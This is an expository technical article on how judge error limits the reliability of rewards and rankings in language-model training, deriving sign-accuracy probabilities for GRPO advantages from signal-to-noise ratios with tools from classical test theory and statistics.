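# Signal-to-noise ratios in reward estimation: how judge error limits the reliability of rankings

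## What is the signal-to-noise ratio of a reward?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that expresses how good an output is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use rewards to train a model towards outputs that score well and, after training, to choose the best of several outputs. The reward comes from a judge. For an arithmetic problem, the judge can be a short program that checks the answer. For an essay or a travel plan, it is more often a person, a model trained to predict people's preferences (a reward model), or a second language model instructed to grade. All of these judges make mistakes. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a reward compares the real differences in quality among a set of responses with the size of those mistakes. The lower the ratio, the more a ranking by score reflects chance rather than quality.

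Suppose a judge grades four responses, A, B, C and D, to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". On a scale from 1 to 10, it gives them 8, 6, 7 and 5. The judge then grades the same four responses again, with the same instructions, and gives them 8, 9, 7 and 6, which moves B from third place to first.

These numbers are invented, but real judges behave similarly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which a language-model judge graded eight machine-made versions of each of 39 tables in three separate runs. All three scores agreed for 214 of the 312 versions (68.6%), but the scores for a single version differed by as much as 25 points. The set of top-scoring versions was the same in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested several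 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended chat questions, and the most consistent judge gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

A judge can therefore give most responses the same scores on a second run and still pick a different one as best. Whether a change in score matters depends on how far apart the responses' scores were.

### Scores as true reward plus error

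The true reward of a response, written R*, is the score it would get from an error-free application of the intended standard. The judge error, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is whatever separates the observed score from that:

observed score = true reward + judge error, or R̂ = R* + ξ

Suppose the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 8, 7, 6 and 5. Subtracting these from the grades gives errors of 0, −1, +1 and 0 in the first grading, and 0, +2, +1 and +1 in the second. In practice nobody sees the true rewards, so nobody can calculate the individual errors. But we may be able to estimate their typical size, which is usually measured by the variance.

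The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. The true rewards 8, 7, 6 and 5 have a mean of 6.5 and lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away from it, so their variance is 1.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 1.1, and is in the same units as the scores. The signal variance, τ² (tau squared), is the variance of true reward across responses to the same prompt. The noise variance, σ² (sigma squared), is the variance of judge error for a given response. It measures how widely the error would scatter if we could draw it repeatedly.

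The simplest version of the model makes some strong assumptions. Errors average out to zero, they have the same variance for every response, and they have nothing to do with the true reward or with one another. It follows that the two variances add:

variance of observed scores = τ² + σ²

This holds over many responses and gradings but may not hold for a small sample. In the first grading above, the observed scores 8, 6, 7 and 5 have a variance of 1.25, the same as the true rewards, because the errors only swapped the scores of B and C. Someone who saw only those four scores could not tell that the judge had made any errors.

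Many calculations also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which about 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The mean and variance determine the whole curve, which makes it possible to convert a ratio of variances into a probability of getting a ranking right. The variances add even without the normality assumption, and Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, builds the same kind of decomposition for educational tests without it.

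### What GRPO does with the scores

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that depends on small score differences within small groups of responses. Judge error would matter less if training depended only on the average score over thousands of responses, since errors in both directions would largely cancel.

The method it descends from, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network called a critic. The critic predicts how much reward to expect, and PPO reinforces a response according to how far it beat the prediction. A critic is expensive; the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the model in training. GRPO drops it and takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. The model in training, known as the policy, produces a group of G responses. The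 judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. *CriticSearch* (2025), on training agents that search the web, gives the usual formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of response i and Aᵢ is its group-relative advantage. Responses that score above the group's average get a positive advantage, and the update makes the policy more likely to produce them. Responses that score below it get a negative advantage and become less likely. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the judge gives one score to the whole response, every token in it has the same advantage.

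Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far a single update can move the policy. Clipping applies to the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model. If an advantage has the wrong sign, these safeguards make the mistaken step smaller but do not correct its direction.

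For the four explanations of the blue sky, the calculation before dividing by the standard deviation runs as follows.

| Response | True reward | True gap from the mean | First score | First advantage | Second score | Second advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.5 | 8 | +1.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| B | 7 | +0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 9 | +1.5 |
| C | 6 | −0.5 | 7 | +0.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| D | 5 | −1.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 6 | −1.5 |

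After the first grading, GRPO would suppress B, which is better than average, and reinforce C, which is worse. Both are sign errors, in which a response above the true average gets a negative advantage or one below it gets a positive advantage. The second grading puts A and B in the wrong order but gets all four signs right, even though its raw errors are larger, because much of the error was common to the whole group. The judge's scores were one point higher on average the second time, and subtracting the mean removed that point. The remaining error is the group-centred noise, which is each response's error minus the average error of its group. In the second grading it is −1, +1, 0 and 0.

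Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. It shrinks the gaps between scores in a group whose scores range widely and stretches them in a group whose scores are nearly equal. If four responses are equally good, all the spread in their scores is judge error, and the division scales this error up or down until the advantages have the same typical size as in a group with large, real differences in quality. The policy then takes a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction. If every score is identical, however, all the advantages are zero, and the only remaining gradient (the direction in which the update moves the model) comes from the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for problems that all or none of the samples solve. When responses are equally good, a judge that gives fine-grained but random scores therefore does harm that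 a judge returning equal scores would avoid.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the advantage in GRPO as depending entirely on a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt. So GRPO's reliability depends on how well a judge can tell those responses apart.

### The ratio and the reliability coefficient

The signal-to-noise ratio puts the two variances over one another:

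SNR = τ² / σ²

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to GRPO in a study of language models that grade shared travel plans for people with conflicting wishes. The numerator is the variance of the true gaps from the group mean, and the denominator is the variance of the judge's error.

Test theorists more often report a different number made from the same ingredients. Reliability, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance in observed scores that is signal:

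ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = SNR / (1 + SNR)

Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression by σ² gives the expression on the right. Solving for SNR gives SNR = ρ / (1 − ρ). Reliability is 0.5 when the SNR is 1, meaning signal and noise are equally large, and rises to 0.8 when the SNR is 4.

| SNR | Reliability ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |

Under the assumptions above, ρ also equals the expected correlation between two independent gradings of the same responses, and the square of the correlation between observed scores and true rewards. If a judge's reliability is 0.5, its scores correlate with the true rewards at about 0.71, so its correlation with a trusted standard can seem high even though half the variance in its scores is noise.

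Reliability and SNR each determine the other, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience, but the scales behave differently. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and equal increases in it require larger increases in SNR near the top. In Brennan's example from test construction, raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more test items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more, because the first step raises SNR from 1 to 1.22 and the second from 9 to 19. Halving the noise variance always doubles the SNR, but its effect on reliability depends on the starting point.

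"Signal-to-noise ratio" (SNR) can mean a ratio of variances, but in imaging it usually means the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A ratio of standard deviations is the square root of a ratio of variances, so the same judge can have an SNR of 4 using variances and 2 using standard deviations. Michael Kane's error-tolerance ratio, an index from test theory, also uses standard deviations. In its simplest form, it divides the standard deviation of the errors by that of the true scores, so smaller values are better. A value of 0.5 corresponds to a reliability of 0.8 and an SNR of 4 using variances. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which quantity is the numerator and whether the ratio is squared.

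### Origins in the theory of tests

This arithmetic is much older than language models. Psychologists and educational testers had the same problem with examinees instead of responses, and their results are now called classical test theory. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace the theory's origins to work Charles Spearman published in 1904. Spearman showed how to correct for the way measurement errors weaken the correlation between two sets of scores. In 1968 Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory one of its most influential statements. A person's observed score equals a true score plus an error. The errors average zero and do not correlate with true scores, so the variances add, and reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance. The model of the previous pages is the same, with a response in place of the person and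 a judge in place of the test.

The term "signal-to-noise ratio" comes from communications engineering, where it compares the strength of a transmission with the strength of the interference. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied it to testing in a 1964 paper. They used "signal" to mean the differences between people that a test is supposed to detect. When the signal is weak and the noise is heavy, the test may miss those differences entirely.

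The meaning of "true score" changes in the move from tests to rewards. In classical test theory, as Lee and Harris explain, the true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. They contrast this with a "platonic" view, on which the true score is the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. Critics regard the platonic score as of little scientific use because abilities are so hard to define. The true reward R* is platonic in this sense, since someone training a model wants good travel plans and has little interest in what a particular judge would say about them on average. A mistake that the judge makes every time, which classical test theory would include in the true score, is therefore an error here, and repetition alone can't reveal it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) accordingly evaluates a judge's agreement with itself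 separately from its agreement with people.

### Relative and absolute error

Classical test theory combines all sources of measurement error into a single term. Cronbach, Gleser and two colleagues later divided that term by source (raters, tasks, occasions) in generalizability theory, whose defining treatment appeared in 1972. Its most useful distinction here is between absolute and relative error. Absolute error is the difference between a person's observed score and their true score. Relative error is the part that remains when each person is compared with the rest of the group, so it excludes anything that raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount.

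Brennan works through an invented writing test in which each person responds to three essay prompts and two raters grade the responses. The true variance between people is 0.25, the absolute error variance is 0.12, and the relative error variance is 0.09. The two error variances differ by 0.03 because the absolute one includes the effects of hard prompts and harsh raters, which lower every writer's score by the same amount. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 2.1 for judging whether a writer has reached a fixed standard, and about 2.8 for ranking the writers.

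Ranking responses to one prompt, or computing a group-relative advantage, only requires scores that are accurate relative to one another. If a judge scores every response a point higher at its second grading, its absolute error may be large, but the ranking and the advantages don't change. Absolute error does matter when scores feed into a decision with a fixed threshold. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that grade student essays, with every judge grading every essay repeatedly. It argues that when scores decide a placement or a pass, fair treatment of students depends on effects such as a rater's severity, not on agreement about rank order.

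Relative scoring cancels out severity only if it is the same for every response in the group. If a training system sends the four responses to four different judges, or to one judge under four different prompts, differences in severity become part of the noise variance and can reverse an advantage like any other error.

### Why a judge has no ratio of its own

The reliability of a judge's scores depends on the responses as well as the judge, because τ² is the variance in quality among the responses. People who run evaluations often call a judge reliable or noisy as if this were a property of the judge alone. Suppose a judge has a noise variance of 1. On responses of very mixed quality, with τ² = 4, its SNR is 4 and its reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in its scores is signal. On responses of nearly equal quality, with τ² = 0.25, the same judge has an SNR of 0.25 and a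 reliability of 0.2.

Test theorists have long known that a test's reliability depends on who takes it. Lee and Harris note that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, while the standard error of measurement, which corresponds to σ, is relatively insensitive to it. A reading test that ranks a whole city's pupils well may be nearly useless for ranking pupils within a class chosen for strong reading.

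The same effect influences the evidence about language-model judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare each pair of answers 50 times and found many unstable verdicts. But both answers in each pair were strong by design, and Yagubyan describes the set-up as a stress test that may understate consistency where quality differs more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges asked for a single overall rating tend to cluster their scores near the top of the scale, and in such a narrow range even small inconsistencies have a large effect. The responses may well differ more than these scores do. If so, the judge is partly responsible for the small spread, and the assumption that its errors are unrelated to true reward looks doubtful.

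The noise variance also depends on the responses being graded. When Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade identical copies of plans for eight travellers, the variance of its scores was 0.26 for low-quality plans and 1.31 for medium-quality ones. They suspect a floor effect for the low-quality plans, since scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. A single value of σ² is therefore an average over responses that the judge scores with different levels of consistency.

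If a policy's responses to a prompt grow more alike during training, τ² shrinks and the SNR falls, even with the same judge. An SNR estimated from the varied responses of an early policy can therefore be far too high for a later one.

### Which differences count as signal

Pooling responses to many prompts can overstate the ratio. Suppose the true rewards are around 9 for responses to an easy prompt and around 3 for responses to a hard one. Within each prompt, the true rewards have a variance of only 0.25, and the judge's noise variance is 1. The pooled variance of true reward is 9.25, of which 9 comes from the gap between the prompts and 0.25 from the differences within them. This gives a pooled SNR of 9.25 and a pooled reliability of 0.90, which most testers would accept for a serious examination. But for choosing among responses to one prompt, the SNR is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.20.

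Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled figure shows that the judge can tell responses to the easy prompt from responses to the hard one. That ability doesn't help GRPO, which removes the difference between prompts by subtracting the group mean before it updates the policy. It also doesn't help a system that generates several responses to a user's question and keeps the best one.

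Yagubyan's study contains an example of this. Besides making pairwise comparisons, each judge scored both answers to 29 questions 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The study summarises these scores with an intraclass correlation, a standard reliability coefficient. The coefficient treats each combination of a question and an answer as a separate item, and counts all stable variation among the items as genuine differences in quality, including variation from one question to the next. But the average scores of the two answers to the same question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, averaged over the questions. Although the coefficient fairly summarises how closely repeated scores resemble each other across the whole collection, it overstates how reliably the judge can pick the better of two answers, because the differences that matter for that choice are much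 smaller than the differences it counts as signal.

*Signal/Noise Ratios for Domain-Referenced Tests* (Brennan and Kane, 1977) derives three ratios for tests that measure people against a body of material instead of against each other. The ratios have the same noise but different signals, depending on the decision the scores are used for. For a reward, the decision is usually a choice between responses to one prompt, so the signal is the variance of true reward within that prompt. A ratio computed over a whole benchmark can't be used for this until the variance within prompts is separated from the variance between them. That requires several responses to each prompt and an independent way to estimate the judge's error, such as repeated gradings or scores from a trusted standard.

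## How likely is a ranking or an advantage sign to be correct at a given ratio?

The smallest ranking has two responses in it. Suppose their true rewards are a distance d apart, and the judge's errors are independent and normal, each with variance σ². The judge puts the two in the right order unless the errors close the gap, so what matters is the difference between the two errors. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, here 2σ². The observed gap therefore follows a normal curve with mean d and standard deviation √2·σ, and the order is right whenever that gap is above zero:

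P(right order) = Φ(d / (√2·σ))

Φ(x), written with a capital phi, is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

The four explanations of the blue sky had true rewards of 8, 7, 6 and 5. If the noise variance is 1, the judge correctly orders responses one point apart 76% of the time, responses two points apart 92% of the time, and A and D, which are three points apart, 98% of the time. In general, the judge orders a pair correctly 90% of the time when their true rewards differ by about 1.8σ.

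Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. On average the judge orders 5.1 of the six pairs correctly, but the full order A, B, C, D is correct only if all three neighbouring pairs are. The judge gets each of these wrong 24% of the time, so the chance that all three are right is at least 28%. If the comparisons were independent, the chance would be 0.76³, or 44%. The actual chance is lower because neighbouring comparisons share a response. For example, an error that raises B's score helps keep B above C but also makes B more likely to overtake A.

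### Thurstone's law

The two-response formula is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, for which no ruler exists. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions don't always give the same verdict. He inferred that a person's reaction to a specimen fluctuates around a usual value, and he called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion. His law in its general form is

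S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, r is the correlation between the fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the value whose Φ equals the proportion of judgments that favour the first specimen. With equal dispersions and no correlation, which Thurstone called Case V, this reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142·x₁₂ in units of the dispersion. That is the two-response formula solved for d.

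Thurstone used the law in the opposite direction. He began with how often people preferred one specimen to another and worked out how far apart the two must be, so that a preference rate of 76% puts them one dispersion apart. This let him treat normality for a single observer as part of the definition of the scale, which he spaced so that the reactions would form a bell curve. The intended standard sets the scale of true reward, so the normality of errors on that scale is an assumption that can be false.

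He also recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", because dispersions can differ. His paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. The distance from B to C is two-thirds of the distance from A to B, yet the law predicts that people will prefer B to A and C to B each 71% of the time, because the specimens' dispersions differ.

If the judge's error variance differs between the two items being compared, √2·σ becomes √(σ₁² + σ₂²). When Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade plans repeatedly, its scores had a variance of 0.26 for low-quality plans and 1.31 for medium-quality plans. If this variance were the model's only error, it would correctly order two plans one point apart 92% of the time when both were low-quality and 73% of the time when both were medium-quality.

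### The noise in a comparison with the group

The group mean that GRPO subtracts from each score contains errors too, including a share of the response's own error, so the noise in the comparison is neither σ² nor 2σ². Zheng and colleagues derive it as follows. The group-centred noise of response j, written ζⱼ (zeta), is

ζⱼ = ξⱼ − (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_G) / G

The response's own error ξⱼ appears once in full and once inside the average, with a weight of 1/G. Collecting the two terms gives

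ζⱼ = (1 − 1/G)·ξⱼ − (1/G)·(the sum of the other G − 1 errors)

If the errors are independent, their variances add after multiplication by the squares of their weights:

Var(ζⱼ) = (1 − 1/G)²·σ² + (G − 1)·σ²/G²

The last term equals (1 − 1/G)·(1/G)·σ². Taking the common factor (1 − 1/G)·σ² out of both terms leaves (1 − 1/G) + 1/G, which is 1, so

Var(ζⱼ) = σ²·(1 − 1/G)

In a group of eight, the response's own error contributes 49/64 of σ² and the other seven errors together contribute 7/64, for a total of 0.875σ². Subtracting the mean adds a little noise from the other responses, but it removes more by taking away an eighth of the response's own error. The derivation doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed.

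When the errors are normal, the group-centred noise is normal too. A response whose true gap from the group mean is Δ* then gets the right sign with probability

P(right sign) = Φ(|Δ*| / (σ·√(1 − 1/G)))

In the blue-sky group of four, with σ = 1, the group-centred noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A and D, which lie 1.5 points from the mean, get the right advantage sign 96% of the time, while B and C, which lie half a point from it, get the right sign 72% of the time.

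### A response one standard deviation from the mean

This probability depends on which response is in question, whereas the SNR describes the whole group. Zheng and colleagues connect the two by choosing a representative response whose true gap is exactly one standard deviation of the group's true rewards, so that |Δ*| = τ. Since τ/σ is the square root of the SNR, the formula becomes their Proposition 2:

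P(right sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

For groups of eight, they calculate that an advantage has the correct sign with probability 0.78 at an SNR of 0.5, 0.86 at 1 (where the judge's noise is as large as the signal), 0.93 at 2 and 0.98 at 4.

With G = 2, the proposition reduces to the two-response formula. Two responses a distance d apart each lie d/2 from their mean, so the signal variance is d²/4 and √SNR is d/(2σ). Dividing √SNR by √(1 − 1/2) multiplies it by √2 and gives d/(√2·σ). This result holds only if the variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by G. Statistical software often divides by G − 1 instead, which inflates the SNR by a seventh for a group of eight.

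Zheng and colleagues call their figure an optimistic estimate because most responses in a group, about 68% if true rewards are normally distributed, lie within one standard deviation of the mean, where signs flip more often. At an SNR of 1 in a group of eight, a response half a standard deviation from the mean gets the right sign 70% of the time, and one a quarter of a standard deviation away does so 61% of the time. This probability approaches 50% as the distance from the mean shrinks to zero.

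Proposition 2 gives the highest average accuracy that any group with that SNR can reach under normal errors, so it overestimates accuracy for nearly every group. The further a response is from the mean, the more likely its advantage sign is to be correct, but each further step adds less than the one before. A group with some responses near the mean and others far from it therefore loses more accuracy on the near ones than it gains on the far ones. A group reaches the maximum only when every response is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, as when four responses are equally good and four equally bad.

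The blue-sky group has evenly spaced rewards and an SNR of 1.25 when σ = 1. Proposition 2 gives a 90% chance that an advantage sign is correct, but the average over the group's four responses is 84%. The gap is larger in a lopsided group, where seven of eight responses are equally good and the eighth is better. At an SNR of 1, the best response almost always gets a positive advantage, but each of the others correctly gets a negative one only 66% of the time. The group average is 70%, while Proposition 2 gives 86%.

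### The average over all responses

To find the accuracy for a typical response, we need the distribution of true rewards. The standard assumption is that the true rewards of the policy's responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance τ². Subtracting the group mean multiplies both the signal variance and the noise variance by (1 − 1/G). This factor cancels in their ratio, so the average accuracy depends only on the SNR.

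We can plot each response as a point, with its true gap on the horizontal axis and its group-centred noise on the vertical axis, each divided by its standard deviation. Because the gap and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the cloud of points is round, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. The true gap is positive to the right of the vertical axis. The observed gap is positive to the right of a tilted line through the centre, along which the noise cancels the true gap. The signs disagree only in the two opposite wedges between that line and the vertical axis.

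The tangent of each wedge's angle is σ/τ, so the angle is arctan(1/√SNR). At an SNR of 1 it is 45 degrees, and two such wedges take up 90 of the 360 degrees, which means that a quarter of the signs are wrong. In general, with angles in radians,

P(right sign, on average) = 1/2 + arctan(√SNR) / π

The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) use the same rotational argument to prove what they call Sheppard's formula, after William Sheppard's 1899 work. The formula gives the probability that two correlated normal variables, here the true and observed gaps, have the same sign. Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, find an equivalent statement in Sheppard's paper and credit Richard Greiner with the form now in common use, which dates from 1909. According to Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, Thomas Stieltjes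 had the theorem before Sheppard.

A randomly chosen pair of responses is in the right order exactly as often as a randomly chosen response has the right advantage sign. This is because, as Hansen and Luo point out, taking the difference between two independent draws doubles both the shared and the total variance, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. At an SNR of 1, its expected value is 0.5, which corresponds to 75% of pairs in the right order.

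A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so at that SNR the judge reverses seven of them on average. Xu and colleagues' variance formula for Kendall's tau implies a standard deviation of about three pairs, so some groups come out nearly in order and others have ten or more reversed pairs.

The table compares the two measures. Zheng and colleagues give the one-deviation figures for ratios from 0.5 to 4, and those in the first and last rows come from the same formula.

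| SNR | Reliability ρ | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean (G = 8) | Right sign or right pair order, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The columns define the signal slightly differently. Proposition 2 uses the spread of true reward within the sampled group, while the averaged formula uses the spread across all responses the policy might produce. For groups of eight, the second spread is larger by a seventh on average. This explains little of the difference between the columns.

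The two measures differ widely at high ratios. A 90% rate needs an SNR of about 1.5 by the one-deviation measure and about 9.5 by the average, and a 95% rate needs about 2.4 and about 40. When the SNR is high, nearly all the remaining errors fall on responses close to the mean, and raising the SNR only narrows the band in which they occur. The band's width is proportional to σ/τ, so halving the average error rate takes roughly four times the SNR. At a reliability of 0.90, one sign in ten is still wrong.

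At low ratios, both probabilities exceed one-half by a margin roughly proportional to the square root of the SNR, so cutting the SNR to a quarter halves that margin. Zheng and colleagues apply this to plans that must satisfy several travellers, scored by a judge whose errors come mainly from shifts in the weight it gives each traveller. If these shifts, and the differences in how well the plan suits each traveller, stay the same size as the group grows, the SNR falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of travellers. Under their formula, a judge with an SNR of 2 for two travellers would have an SNR of about 0.9 for eight, and the one-deviation probability would fall from 0.93 to 0.84. This is a limiting case, and in their own measurements with Gemini-3-Flash, shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores.

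### How much the sign errors matter

The averaged measure counts every wrong sign equally, including those on responses that are almost exactly average. A wrong sign there does little harm, because it makes little difference whether the policy produces slightly more or slightly fewer average responses. Another measure weights each response by the size of its true gap and asks what share of the total weight has the right sign. Applying the weights to the same round cloud of points gives a simple result:

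gap-weighted accuracy = (1 + √ρ) / 2

where ρ is the reliability. This comes to 0.79 at an SNR of 0.5, 0.85 at 1 and 0.95 at 4. For ratios up to about 1 it is close to Proposition 2, so the one-deviation figure can serve as a rough guide to how much of the important signal survives, even though it overstates how many signs are right.

Both averages describe groups that share one SNR, but in training the SNR differs from prompt to prompt. Take a judge with an SNR of 0.25 on half its prompts and 4 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 75%, the same as for a judge with an SNR of 1 on every prompt. Averaging the SNRs first gives 2.1, which predicts an accuracy of 81%. This method always overestimates accuracy when the SNR varies, because a given increase in SNR improves accuracy less when the SNR is already high.

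Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps groups with low signal-to-noise ratios influential. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses this for recommender models whose rewards are estimated from a limited number of people's responses. Whenever the scores in a group are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to G − 1. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores one step higher, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, whether the step is a tenth of a point or ten points. When the real differences are about as small as the estimation noise, the signs of the advantages depend on which people happened to respond. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead would keep such advantages small, in proportion to the group's spread.

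### When true rewards or errors are not normal

The averaged formula assumes that both the true rewards and the errors are normally distributed. Hansen and Luo, who study correlations between stock returns, show that the underlying sign formula holds for all elliptical distributions without a lump of probability at the centre. Elliptical distributions have contours of equal probability that are ellipses, and some have much heavier tails than the normal. The sign formula therefore still applies to a judge when the spread of quality and the size of the errors vary in proportion from prompt to prompt.

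They also plot two cases outside this family, and the normal formula approximates both well. One has the same structure as a judged reward, a signal plus independent noise, and both parts follow triangular distributions. But they warn that the approximation can fail badly, for example when a lot of probability sits near zero, where it affects the signs but hardly changes the correlation. A policy that writes many nearly identical answers and an occasional disaster would produce such a distribution. The disasters supply most of the signal variance, so the SNR looks high even though the judge orders the other answers almost at random.

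How much can the SNR guarantee if the errors have an unknown shape? The answer depends on the quantity inside Φ in Proposition 2, which is the true gap in units of the noise:

k = √SNR / √(1 − 1/G)

Cantelli's inequality limits how often any variable can fall a given distance below its mean, using only its variance. For a response one standard deviation above the group mean, it gives

P(right sign) ≥ k² / (1 + k²)

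At an SNR of 1 in a group of eight, k is 1.07 and the guarantee is 0.53, barely better than chance. At an SNR of 0.5, the guarantee is 0.36, so the judge could be wrong more often than right. This can happen when a few errors are extreme. If the judge gives one response a score that is far too high, the group mean rises, and several better-than-average responses fall below it and get negative advantages.

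The same lopsided errors make it easier to get the sign right for responses below the mean. For one response a standard deviation above the mean and one a standard deviation below it, the average sign accuracy is at least one-half if the noise has the same distribution for both. At an SNR of 1 in a group of eight, it is at least 0.56.

Much stronger guarantees are available if the errors are symmetric around zero and have a single peak there. The group-centred noise then has the same two properties, since adding or subtracting independent errors of this kind preserves both. Gauss's inequality, from 1823, limits how often such a variable can be far from its peak. Because half of the large deviations go in the harmless direction, it yields

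P(right sign) ≥ 1/2 + k / (2√3) when k is at most 2/√3 (about 1.15), and

P(right sign) ≥ 1 − 2 / (9k²) when k is larger.

At an SNR of 1 in a group of eight, this guarantees about 0.81, close to the 0.86 for normal errors.

| SNR (G = 8) | Normal errors | Symmetric, single-peaked errors: at least | Any independent errors with equal variance: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
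| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

For a response one standard deviation from the mean, guaranteeing at least a 90% chance of the correct advantage sign requires an SNR of about 1.9 if the judge's errors are symmetric and single-peaked, and about 7.9 if the shape of their distribution is unknown. These figures hold only if the errors average zero and are independent across responses, and Zheng and colleagues expect real judges to violate both conditions.

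Which of the last two columns applies depends on where the scores fall on the judge's scale. In the middle of a ten-point scale, a judge can err in either direction, so symmetric errors are plausible. At either end, it can err only toward the middle. If a judge gives mostly scores near the top, its errors on the best responses are therefore likely to be asymmetric, and the 0.81 guarantee may not hold.

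## What happens to the probability as the group grows?

GRPO typically averages rewards over 4 to 16 responses per prompt. Each extra response takes computing time to generate and score, so it matters whether larger groups produce more reliable advantages. For a judge with an SNR of 1, the chance that an advantage has the correct sign can fall, stay the same or rise as the group grows, depending on which responses we count and which average we compare them with.

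### Three answers for the same judge

The probability that a response gets the right sign falls as the group grows, by Proposition 2. For a response one standard deviation from its group's mean, it is 0.92 in a group of two, 0.86 in a group of eight and 0.84 in an unlimited group. It falls because subtracting the mean removes half of the response's own error in a group of two, but only an eighth in a group of eight.

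This comparison keeps the spread within the sampled group constant, which makes small groups look better than they should. If two responses each lie τ from their mean, they are 2τ apart. But two random responses from a policy whose true rewards have standard deviation τ are on average only 1.13τ apart. When G is 2, Proposition 2 therefore describes a pair that is unusually easy to rank.

If we instead keep the policy constant, assume the true rewards of its responses are normally distributed, and average over all its responses, the probability is 0.75 at every group size. A larger group has wider true gaps but also keeps more of each response's own error, so the factor 1 − 1/G cancels.

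Both answers compare a response with the true mean of its own group, which may be higher or lower than the policy's expected true reward. Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce each of the four explanations of the blue sky, so its expected true reward is 6.5. If it samples only A and B, with true rewards of 8 and 7, B gets an advantage of −0.5 even with an error-free judge. The update then makes B less likely, although B is better than the policy's average.

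To include this kind of mistake, we can compare the sign of the advantage with the sign of the response's true gap from the policy's expected reward. That gap has variance τ². The advantage, before division by the standard deviation, has variance (τ² + σ²)(1 − 1/G). The two quantities share the response's true reward, minus the 1/G of it that the group mean takes away, so their covariance is τ²(1 − 1/G). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

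r = τ²(1 − 1/G) / (τ·√((τ² + σ²)(1 − 1/G))) = √(ρ(1 − 1/G))

Sheppard's formula converts this correlation into a probability that the signs agree:

P(right sign against the policy's average) = 1/2 + arcsin(√(ρ(1 − 1/G))) / π

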